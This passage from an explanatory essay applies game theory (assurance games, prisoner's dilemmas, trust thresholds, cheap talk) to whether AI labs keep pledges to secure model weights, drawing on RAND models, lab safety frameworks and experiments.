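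With other shared benefits, contributions add up. Each household that burns less coal makes the air a little cleaner whatever its neighbours do. Hirshleifer called this case summation, and economists now often call it total effort.

The difference is enough to change which game the labs are playing. Suppose both labs start from a payoff of P = 2, keeping the pledge subtracts 4 from a lab's payoff, and each lab gets a benefit of 6 if both keep it. R is then 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. With total effort, each lab that keeps its pledge adds 3 to each lab's benefit. With a weakest link, neither lab gets any benefit unless both keep their pledges.

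| | Both keep (R) | It alone cuts corners (T) | Both cut corners (P) | It alone keeps (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total effort** | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Weakest link** | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

When security depends on the labs' total effort, T exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A lab that keeps its pledge gives up 4 to gain 3, while its rival gains another 3 without giving up anything for it. Each lab would rather benefit from the other's contribution without making its own, which economists call free riding. When security depends on the weakest link, a lab can't free-ride, because if it cuts corners it loses the whole benefit too. The common assurance game, with T = 3 and S = 0, lies between these two pure cases.

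Protecting weights can resemble either a weakest-link good or a total-effort good. It is close to a weakest-link good if the only thief is a government that needs a single model. It is closer to a total-effort good if several groups want weights and each theft adds to the danger, because every well-guarded lab then helps regardless of what the others do. Warnings about new attacks are also closer to a total-effort good, since they are useful to other labs even if only one lab shares them. A lab might therefore match its rivals in guarding weights but still free-ride on their warnings.

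### How much trust a lab needs

The payoffs of an assurance game also determine how confident a lab must be of its rival before it should keep its own pledge. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival keeping. Its expected payoff is

- pR + (1 − p)S if it keeps its pledge, and
- pT + (1 − p)P if it cuts corners.

Keeping is at least as good as cutting corners when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). The left side is what the lab gains by keeping if its rival keeps, multiplied by the chance of that. The right side is what it loses by keeping if its rival cuts corners, again multiplied by the chance. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability at which the lab should keep its pledge:

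p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the common numbers, p* = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival is 80% likely to keep its pledge expects 3.2 from keeping its own and 2.8 from cutting corners, so it keeps its pledge. At 50%, it expects 2 from keeping its pledge and 2.5 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. In the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5, the formula gives 2 / (−1 + 2) = 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the lab expects more from cutting corners however much it trusts its rival.

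A pledge can be almost as hard to sustain in an assurance game as in a prisoner's dilemma. If T were 3.9, just below R, p* would be about 95%, and a small doubt about its rivals would stop a lab from keeping a pledge it wanted to keep. If instead keeping the pledge alone did less damage, so that S were 1, p* would fall to 50%.

Extra rivals make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a lab has four rivals, thinks each is 90% likely to keep its pledge, and gets the same payoffs from one careless rival as from four. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four keep their pledges is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This is just under the 2/3 threshold, so the lab should cut corners even though it expects each rival to keep its pledge.

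### Why two willing labs may both cut corners

When p* is above one half, as it is here, cutting corners is what the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk-dominant. In a game like this one, where both players face the same payoffs, this means it does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to keep the pledge or cut corners. Cutting corners brings an average of (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 and keeping the pledge brings (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, so cutting corners is the safer choice for a lab that has no idea what its rival will do.

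Suppose A and B both have T = 3 and both want to keep their pledges. A may still worry that B doubts A and will cut corners as a precaution, and B may have the same worry about A. If this worry lowers A's estimate of the chance that B will keep its pledge to below 2/3, A cuts corners. B does the same if it expects this, and both labs' fears prove correct. Doubt about a rival's motives makes this outcome more likely, but it can happen even when each lab knows that the other would like to keep its pledge.

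Game theorists have disagreed about which equilibrium players will reach. Harsanyi and Selten argued that rational players would choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but Harsanyi later favoured the risk-dominant one. In some models, players usually make the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally make mistakes. These players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, although players who imitate each other instead can end up at the better one.

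Experiments give some grounds for hope. Bortolotti, Devetag and Ortmann (2016) asked groups to count and sort coins for a bonus that depended on the errors of each group's worst performer. The groups failed to coordinate at first, but about 80% succeeded when they repeated the task.

### The trust dilemma between states

The case for an assurance game has also come up in the debate over whether the United States should race China to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopted two assumptions that advocates of racing make: ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well-informed and concerned above all with survival.

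They argued that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, even for the leader. A rival might attack to stop the project. The leader might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the armies of superpowers. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's own institutions. A state that believed its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too, which makes the race a trust dilemma, or assurance game.

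In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their description of the game implies that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The trust threshold is then 1 / (8 + 1) = 1/9, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1/9 chance that its rival will too, even if it thinks the rival will probably race. This fits their conclusion that a treaty could work even if verification is far from perfect.

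The threshold falls only if R rises relative to T or P falls relative to S. A wider gap between the two equilibria therefore does not always lower it, contrary to what Katzke and Futerman held. If R and T both rose by 10 in the labs' game, mutual security would be far better than mutual carelessness, but p* would still be 2/3.

In another example from the same paper, the United States needs much more trust in China before it will hold back. It believes it has a 90% chance of controlling its own ASI and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards losing control and falling under China's power as equally bad. Building ASI therefore carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of a domestic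 takeover, which Katzke and Futerman count as further reasons not to race.

The argument is about states and does not transfer easily to labs. A state that races to ASI risks its own survival, which puts T far below R. A lab that neglects security risks a loss it would often survive, and outsiders bear much of the harm. States could watch for the huge data centres an ASI project would need, but a lab's rivals cannot see its security from outside. Even if labs are in an assurance game, they may need far more trust than the 1/9 in Katzke and Futerman's table.

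### Promises that depend on rivals

Katzke and Futerman suggest that players in a trust dilemma can build confidence through conditional commitments. When one player credibly commits to cooperate if the other does, the other has reason to commit as well. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both tie their safeguards to their rivals', but their clauses mostly set out what each lab may do if a rival is careless.

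Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest in the list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. Its security levels broadly follow RAND's:

| When AI could... | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| add to the expected severe harm from weapons such as chemical or biological ones, from cyberattacks or from large-scale manipulation | Level 2+, which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states |
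| substantially accelerate AI progress | Level 3 |
| fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4, which the company stresses the whole field must adopt |

But Google DeepMind can accept less than the recommended level. It may judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks.

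OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a more demanding clause. If another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Elsewhere, the framework counts security controls as safeguards, so the clause probably covers the protection of weights.

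Fortune (2025) reported that part of the criticism of the 2025 framework concerned this clause. The wording may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update when it classified the company's new model, Astra.

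The two clauses would have different effects if every lab adopted the same one. Under Google DeepMind's clause, two labs at SL4 could each judge their security adequate because it matched the other's, but so could two labs at SL2. Either level could last, much as either equilibrium can in an assurance game. Under OpenAI's clause, neither lab could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would have to stay above the other. But if a single lab without such a clause neglected its security, all the others would have grounds to drop to just above its level.

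### Telling a condition from an excuse

These clauses, like Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, would suit both a lab that fears being the only one to keep its pledge and a lab that wants an excuse for lax security. The clearest test would be whether a lab kept its pledge when it knew that its rivals were guarding their weights well.

Without such a period, outsiders can look at how a lab applies its condition. A lab that sincerely wants to match its rivals has reason to find out what they are doing and to say in advance what evidence would change its own security level. OpenAI's promise to confirm and announce a rival's lapse is consistent with this. But an internal OpenAI group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's conditions do not apply to that decision. OpenAI does promise to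 publish its reasoning for major deployments. Google DeepMind's clause sets no standard of proof and does not require the company to announce that it has relied on a rival's weaker security.

It also matters who decides whether a lab has met the condition. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, generally welcomed the update but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outsiders also can't tell whether a lab has lowered its level of protection if it never made clear what level it promised. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, considered the framework not much of a commitment, partly because it specified little about the level of assurance.

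A lab's willingness to match its rivals' stronger safeguards is better evidence for the assurance reading than its right to match their weaker ones, especially if the step is burdensome, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators and began its embedded assessments. Both companies' clauses imply that a lab would tighten its security somewhat after a rival improves, since the improvement removes the grounds for a lower level, but neither clause sets a deadline for restoring the old level. If a lab relaxed its security after a rival's proven lapse and tightened it again soon after the rival had fixed the problem, it would be hard to argue that the lapse had been only an excuse.

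## What decides which game the labs are in

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game in the common example differ only in T, which depends on whether the gain from being the only one to cut corners outweighs the added risk of theft. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), analyses a similar trade-off and works out exactly where one game turns into the other. It models two countries, such as the United States and China, that can speed up their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

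### RAND's one-shot model

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, since the loser can still adopt the technology.
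- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates, for example from misuse of AGI, loss of control over it or conflict between great powers.

The table gives a country's expected payoff in each situation, first in general and then for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| | General formula | Example |
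|---|---|---|
| **Both at baseline (R)** | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 |
| **It alone accelerates (T)** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 8 − c |
| **Both accelerate (P)** | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 − c |
| **It alone stays at baseline (S)** | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4 − c |

A country is tempted to accelerate alone if T is greater than R:

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B

Moving the A and B terms to one side and c to the other gives the dividing line:

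(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The first bracket is how much a country improves its chance of winning by accelerating alone, and the second is how much more the winner gets than the loser. If their product exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the product is less than c, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, which here has the same structure as an assurance game.

In the example, the product is 0.25 × 8 = 2. With c = 1, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 3, so each country accelerates no matter what the other does. With c = 3, the payoffs are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, so a country prefers the baseline pace if its rival does too.

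Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium in either case. If one country accelerates, both suffer the loss c whatever the other does, so the other can improve its chance of winning by accelerating without adding to its loss. In this model, even an enormous risk cannot by itself make restraint the only stable outcome.

The formula for the trust threshold becomes very simple here. R − T equals c minus the product, and P − S equals the product, so

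p* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

With c = 3, p* is 2/3, as in the labs' assurance game. If c is only 2.1, a country must be about 95% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, but if c is 10, 20% is enough. Crossing the dividing line therefore makes little difference at first, because a country just past it still needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also built a repeated version, in which the returns from interim progress matter as well.

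### Applying the model to labs

RAND's model does not cover the tactics of individual firms or the theft of weights, so applying it to labs' security pledges is an inference.

For labs, A and B could be the values of having the best and the second-best model. The difference may be smaller than in a race to AGI, because a lab that falls behind can catch up with its next model. If B were 6 instead of 2, the line in the example would fall from 2 to 1, and a smaller risk would be enough to make the game an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma view of the AGI race too, partly because its advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing.

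The chance x depends on how much the pledged security slows research. If the pledge delays a lab by a few days, x might be 0.45, which puts the line at 0.4. If it requires a pause of years, as Karnofsky feared for defences against the best-resourced states, x might be 0.05, which puts the line at 3.6. With c = 2, the same two labs would be in an assurance game over the modest pledge and a prisoner's dilemma over the strict one.

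But a stricter pledge would usually raise c too, since c is the harm a lab expects from thefts that the pledged security would have prevented. The strict pledge leads to a prisoner's dilemma only if the lab values the added protection less than the lost speed.

Labs also save money by cutting corners, which RAND's model does not count. If the saving is m, a lab is tempted to cheat when

m + (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

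With m = 1, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 3. The labs' common example has the same threshold, because a lab that cheats alone gains 1 in money and 2 in speed, for a total of 3. Its expected loss from theft was 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is below the threshold, and 4 in the assurance game, which is above it.

Each lab has to estimate these quantities, and its choice depends on its estimates even if they are wrong. Abraham and colleagues assumed that both countries assess the risks in the same way, but two labs might not. If one lab estimates the harm to itself from cheating alone at 4 and the other estimates it at 2, only the first will want to match a careful rival.

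Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a related result for two firms that seek only profit. In their model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the better of the two firms' systems gets ahead of safety, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood grows, or at least does not fall, as the gap widens. The outcome depends on the level of risk:

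- At low risk, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a lasting joint slowdown.
- At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, much as in an assurance game.
- At high risk, slowing down is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

Faster progress in safety and more patient firms make slowing down easier to sustain. This result does not require goodwill, since the firms in this model ignore harm to the public. But it holds only if a disaster would ruin both firms, and the theft of one lab's weights would rarely do that.

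### When the harm falls unevenly

RAND's model assumes that the two countries are harmed equally, whichever of them accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledged that one country might be better at passing the risks on to others. Labs can also pass risks on to others.

Suppose a theft does 6 units of harm, and A, B and x are as before. If one lab is careless, the thief steals its model. If both are careless, the thief steals only one model, which is equally likely to be either lab's. The cases in the following table differ only in who bears the harm.

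| Harm to careless lab | Harm to rival | Harm to public | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game, p* = 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Assurance game, p* = 1/3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The total harm is the same in every row, but a lab is tempted to cheat alone whenever its own share of it is below 2. Penalties that move part of the harm back to the careless lab can therefore change the game even if they prevent no thefts.

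Abraham and colleagues also assumed that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. With labs, carelessness at two companies might lead to two thefts. If each lab then lost 6 instead of 3, the first row would have P = 0, which is less than S = 1. A lab would do better to keep its pledge even if its rival had broken its own, so it would no longer matter whether the labs trusted each other.

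### What moves each payoff

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. One is trust, which corresponds to p, the probability a lab assigns to its rival keeping its pledge. The other four each correspond to one of the four payoffs.

| Factor | Change in the game | What can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Higher p | Companies show each other what they intend and what they are doing |
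| **Shared upside** | Higher R | Customers pay more for safe products |
| **Low exposure** | Higher S | Customers reward a careful company even if its rival is careless; losing the race costs little |
| **Low advantage** | Lower T | Courts hold careless companies liable; no rival is close behind |
| **Shared downside** | Lower P | Regulators fine every company that invests too little; customers pay less for unsafe products |

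One fact about the industry can affect several factors at once. When the leading companies are closely matched, each gains more by cheating, so T rises. Each also knows that its rivals face the same temptation, which lowers p. A company that underestimates the dangers of its systems has a similar effect, because it sees less reason to keep its pledge, and companies that are more cautious trust it less. If a company would especially dislike a particular rival winning, being the only one to keep its pledge is worse for it, so S falls.

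Companies can change some of these facts themselves. Askell and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if the project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. Such a promise would make losing the race less harmful to the other project and give both less reason to hurry.

Companies in other industries, such as drug makers, also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't always neglect safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. The same pressures on AI labs would lower T, the payoff to a lab that breaks its pledge while the others keep theirs.

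In the common assurance game, raising R or S by 1, or lowering T or P by 1, reduces the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, only changes to R and T can make mutual security stable, because S and P do not affect a lab that is certain its rival will keep its pledge. If S rose above P while T stayed at 5, the game would become chicken, in which one lab keeps its pledge and the other takes advantage of it.

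Helping a lab that keeps its pledge when others break theirs could therefore be enough to sustain a pledge in an assurance game, but it would not remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. As Askell and colleagues noted, any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A government that doesn't know which game the labs are in would do better to start with measures that raise R or lower T.

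### Leaders and laggards

The analysis so far has assumed that both labs are equally likely to win. A lab with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, because it will probably stay ahead anyway. Askell and colleagues made this point about races without a finish line.

An adapted version of RAND's model can show the difference. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of staying first if both labs keep their pledges or both cut corners. Its chance rises to 90% if it alone cuts corners and falls to 60% if only the laggard does. Let A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1.

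| | Both keep (R) | It alone cuts corners (T) | Both cut corners (P) | It alone keeps (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| **Laggard** | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The leader has the payoffs of an assurance game, and the laggard has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating alone raises the leader's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.8, less than c. It raises the laggard's chance by 20 points, which is worth 1.6, more than c. Both labs end up cutting corners, as in the example of Anthropic and a less cautious rival.

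The leader's own losses from theft may change this result, because the leader remains a target even if the laggard is careless. Suppose the leader loses a further 2 whenever it cuts corners. Its T falls to 6.2 and its P to 5.4, so it does better by keeping its pledge whatever the laggard does. The laggard still cuts corners, but the leader's model, which is the best one, stays protected.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar outcome in a model of two states that decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The paper is a preprint that has not undergone peer review. Its model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and varies the gap between the states and the cost of losing control. There are four types of situation, which the paper calls worlds:

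- In **Safe Harmony**, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- In **Preemption**, both race. This is the usual outcome when they are almost level and fear each other's victory more than catastrophe. It includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In **Trust**, the states are in an assurance game.
- In **Subversion**, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

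Similarly, when firms slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the one behind races until it catches up, while the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety. In both models, the laggard can be less cautious even when a disaster would hurt everyone. A lagging lab may have even more incentive to cut corners, since thieves have less reason to steal an inferior model.

However, a lead does not guarantee that a lab will be careful, because it protects the leader only if the laggard cannot close the gap quickly by cutting corners. If the laggard's carelessness reduced the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 30%, the leader would lose much more by keeping the pledge alone, and avoiding the further loss of 2 from theft would no longer be enough reason to keep it.

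Developers can also differ in how many rivals they have. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated populations of developers in which successful strategies spread. In short races where unsafe developers were 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the risk of disaster was between about 33% and 78%, developers tended to be unsafe, although safety was better for them collectively. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few.

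Cimpeanu and colleagues suggested that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of firms. But they simulated at least 100 developers, while the leading AI labs are few and mostly compete directly with one another.

### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that players work out which choice gives them the best outcome. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and based their main analysis on 338 people in 172 pairs.

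Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. They could see each other's previous choice and current position. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, giving the race an expected length of nine rounds. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

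Choosing Unsafe also increased a player's risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment, and a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced half of it. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and that player lost everything they had earned in the race. Unlike the theft of weights, a setback did not harm the rival or the public.

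Players also earned points in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A single round is a game of deadlock. A player scores higher by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and both score higher when both choose Unsafe (2 each) than when both choose Safe (1 each). The risk of a setback counts only at the end, when it can leave players worse off for having chosen Unsafe.

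Suppose each player chooses either Safe in every round of the race or Unsafe in every round. Two Safe players expect 59 points each, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two Unsafe players would each get 50 + 18 = 68 without setbacks, but a 60% risk of a setback reduces the expected total to 27.2. Both players therefore do better if both choose Safe. This makes the race a social dilemma, where choices that benefit each player individually leave everyone worse off.

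| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Alone Unsafe (T) | Both Unsafe (P) | Alone Safe (S) | Game | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 55.8% |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56.4% |

If players had only these two strategies, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma for maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, a range Fernández Domingos and Han did not test. The trust threshold is about 68% at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 3% at 90%. Players who chose one strategy for the whole race should therefore have been far more willing to play Safe at 90% than at 60%.

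The researchers had predicted more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. After seeing that participants did not behave as their original model predicted, the researchers added a 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

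One reason may be that players could change course during the race. If a rival always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once to gain half a step, then play Safe from then on and win with very little risk. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium when players can respond to each other, even at a maximum risk of 90%. A lab might likewise gain more from one brief lapse in security than from open neglect.

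The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the simpler statistical models, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. This resembles a lab in an assurance game matching what it sees its rival do. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warned that it does not prove one player's choice caused the other's.

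The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, players were more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were. This result was barely significant when the analysis controlled for players' first choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.113). The experiment therefore only tentatively supports the idea that a lab losing the race will be the first to cut corners.

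## What a pledge tells a rival whose motives are unknown

A lab usually can't tell whether its rival would gain by cheating alone, because that depends on how much the rival values a head start and how much it fears theft, and outsiders can only guess at both. A lab with T = 3 is an assurance-type lab, and a lab with T = 5 is a dilemma-type lab. Lab A is an assurance-type lab and must decide whether to keep its pledge without knowing B's type.

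A dilemma-type rival cuts corners whatever A does, so the chance that B keeps its pledge is at most the chance that B is an assurance-type lab. A should keep its own pledge only if the chance that B keeps reaches the trust threshold of 2/3. If A thinks the chance of a dilemma-type rival is above 1/3, it should therefore cut corners even if every assurance-type rival keeps its pledge. At 40%, for example, A expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from keeping its pledge and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from cutting corners.

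In practice the limit is lower, because an assurance-type B has the same doubts about A. If A sees a 20% chance that B is a dilemma type and thinks an assurance-type B is 80% likely to keep its pledge, the chance that B will keep its pledge is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is just too low for A to keep its own.

### How mistrust spreads

If there are only these two types, two assurance-type labs can still keep their pledges despite a 10% chance that a rival is the dilemma type. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that a small chance of a dilemma-type rival can do far more damage when rivals' motives differ by degree. The paper is about two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons, but its argument also applies to other games in which two players would like to cooperate but are unsure of each other.

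In the labs' terms, with R = 4, the other payoffs in their model are

T = 4 + μ − c, P = 4 − c, S = 4 − d

A lab loses c by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. It also gains μ if it alone cuts corners, and it loses d if it alone keeps its pledge. In the common assurance game, c = 2, μ = 1 and d = 4. Each lab knows its own c but not its rival's. A lab whose c is below μ gets more from cheating alone (T) than from both labs keeping their pledges (R), which makes it a committed cheater.

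Let d = 4 and μ = 0.3, and let a lab's c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3. One lab in ten is then a committed cheater, and the rest would keep their pledges if they were sure of their rivals. But consider a lab with c = 0.5, for which T is 3.8 and P is 3.5. If only the committed cheaters cut corners, it expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from keeping and 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 3.77 from cutting corners. If more rivals cut corners, keeping does even worse by comparison. The lab therefore cuts corners, as does every other lab with c below 0.67. That brings the share of labs cutting corners to 22%, which is enough to worry labs with a slightly higher c:

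| Step in the reasoning | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labs that cut corners** | 10% | 22% | 38% | 56% | 79% | 100% |

If μ were 0.03, only 1% of labs would be committed cheaters. The spiral would take twelve steps instead of five, but it would still end with every lab cutting corners.

Baliga and Sjöström found the exact condition for this. For every value of c in the range, d times the chance that a rival's c is no higher must be at least c. All players then arm, however rare the committed cheaters are. In the example, this product is (c/3) × 4, which is never below c. If strongly tempted rivals are rare enough, the condition fails and the spiral can stop partway.

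The spiral can also stop if some players stay peaceful whatever the other does, as in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011), a simpler account of the same model. If c in the example ranged up to 5 instead of 3, a fifth of labs would keep their pledges regardless, and the spiral would stop with 23% of labs cutting corners. The spiral does not start at all if everyone knows one player's payoffs and that player is not close to being a committed cheater. The few leading labs probably know more about each other than the players in this model do, so a complete collapse of trust seems less likely among them.

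### When a promise can restore trust

Economists call a pledge "cheap talk" if outsiders can neither check nor enforce it, since making it requires no sacrifice and binds no one. Baliga and Sjöström asked whether cheap talk could stop the spiral. In their extended game, each player first announces "Dove" or "Hawk", then decides whether to arm. For labs, "Dove" would mean signing a pledge and "Hawk" would mean openly refusing.

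Baliga and Sjöström proved that a pledge cannot work by having tempted labs refuse and all the others sign, because a strongly tempted lab would also sign to put its rival off guard. They found that a different arrangement can work. The least tempted labs sign because they want mutual security, the most tempted sign to exploit it, and those in the middle refuse because they most want to know what the rival will do.

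| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab signs** | The least tempted keep, the most tempted cut corners | Both cut corners |
| **Lab refuses** | Both cut corners | Both keep |

A lab that refuses to sign always makes the same choice as its rival. If both labs refuse, they can trust each other, because a committed cheater would have signed. If both sign, neither can be certain of the other, but each knows that its rival is not one of the moderately tempted labs, which refuse. Without that middle group, fear no longer spreads from the most tempted labs to the least tempted.

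This works only if committed cheaters are very rare. With the numbers above and 1% committed cheaters, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give a 66% chance that both labs keep their pledges, compared with zero if they can't talk. With 0.1% committed cheaters, the chance is 87%. Above about 7%, this kind of equilibrium does not exist, so it could not help in the original example, which had 10%.

Even when talk works, a committed cheater sometimes exploits an honest rival. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to respect the limit.

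Signing is informative in this model because some labs that are not committed cheaters refuse to sign. But companies signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments alongside their rivals. If refusing would have embarrassed a company in front of governments, labs in the middle group also had a reason to sign, and a rival could learn little about their motives from their signatures.

### Aumann's objection

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate can be worthless even if both players are known to be in an assurance game. His example has R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0:

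| | B keeps | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The trust threshold here is 7/8. Even if A plans to play safe by cutting corners, it wants B to keep its pledge, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. A will therefore promise to keep its own pledge, whatever it plans to do, to encourage B to keep its pledge too. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". Harsanyi came to favour the risk-dominant equilibrium partly because of this argument.

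The same objection applies to the labs' common assurance game, in which a lab that cuts corners gets 3 if its rival keeps its pledge and 2 if it doesn't. The objection would not apply if these two payoffs, T and P, were equal, as in the pure weakest-link case, because a lab that planned to cut corners would then gain nothing by deceiving its rival.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) separated two properties that make a promise believable. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. When two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, that statement has both properties. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither. In Aumann's game, the promise is self-committing, because A would do best by keeping its pledge if it thought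 B believed it, but it is not self-signalling.

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do much to help players reach the better outcome. They pointed to companies that try to fix prices. An invitation to collude may not be self-signalling either, since each firm wants its rival to restrict output whatever the firm itself plans to do. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and experiments generally support this caution.

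### Promises in the laboratory

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. They played ten rounds in changing pairs for small sums of money. In most sessions, one member of each pair sent a note stating their intended choice, and then both chose. Charness used three versions of the assurance game, including one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. For comparison, he also ran sessions without notes, sessions in which senders chose before writing their notes, and a prisoner's dilemma.

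| | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
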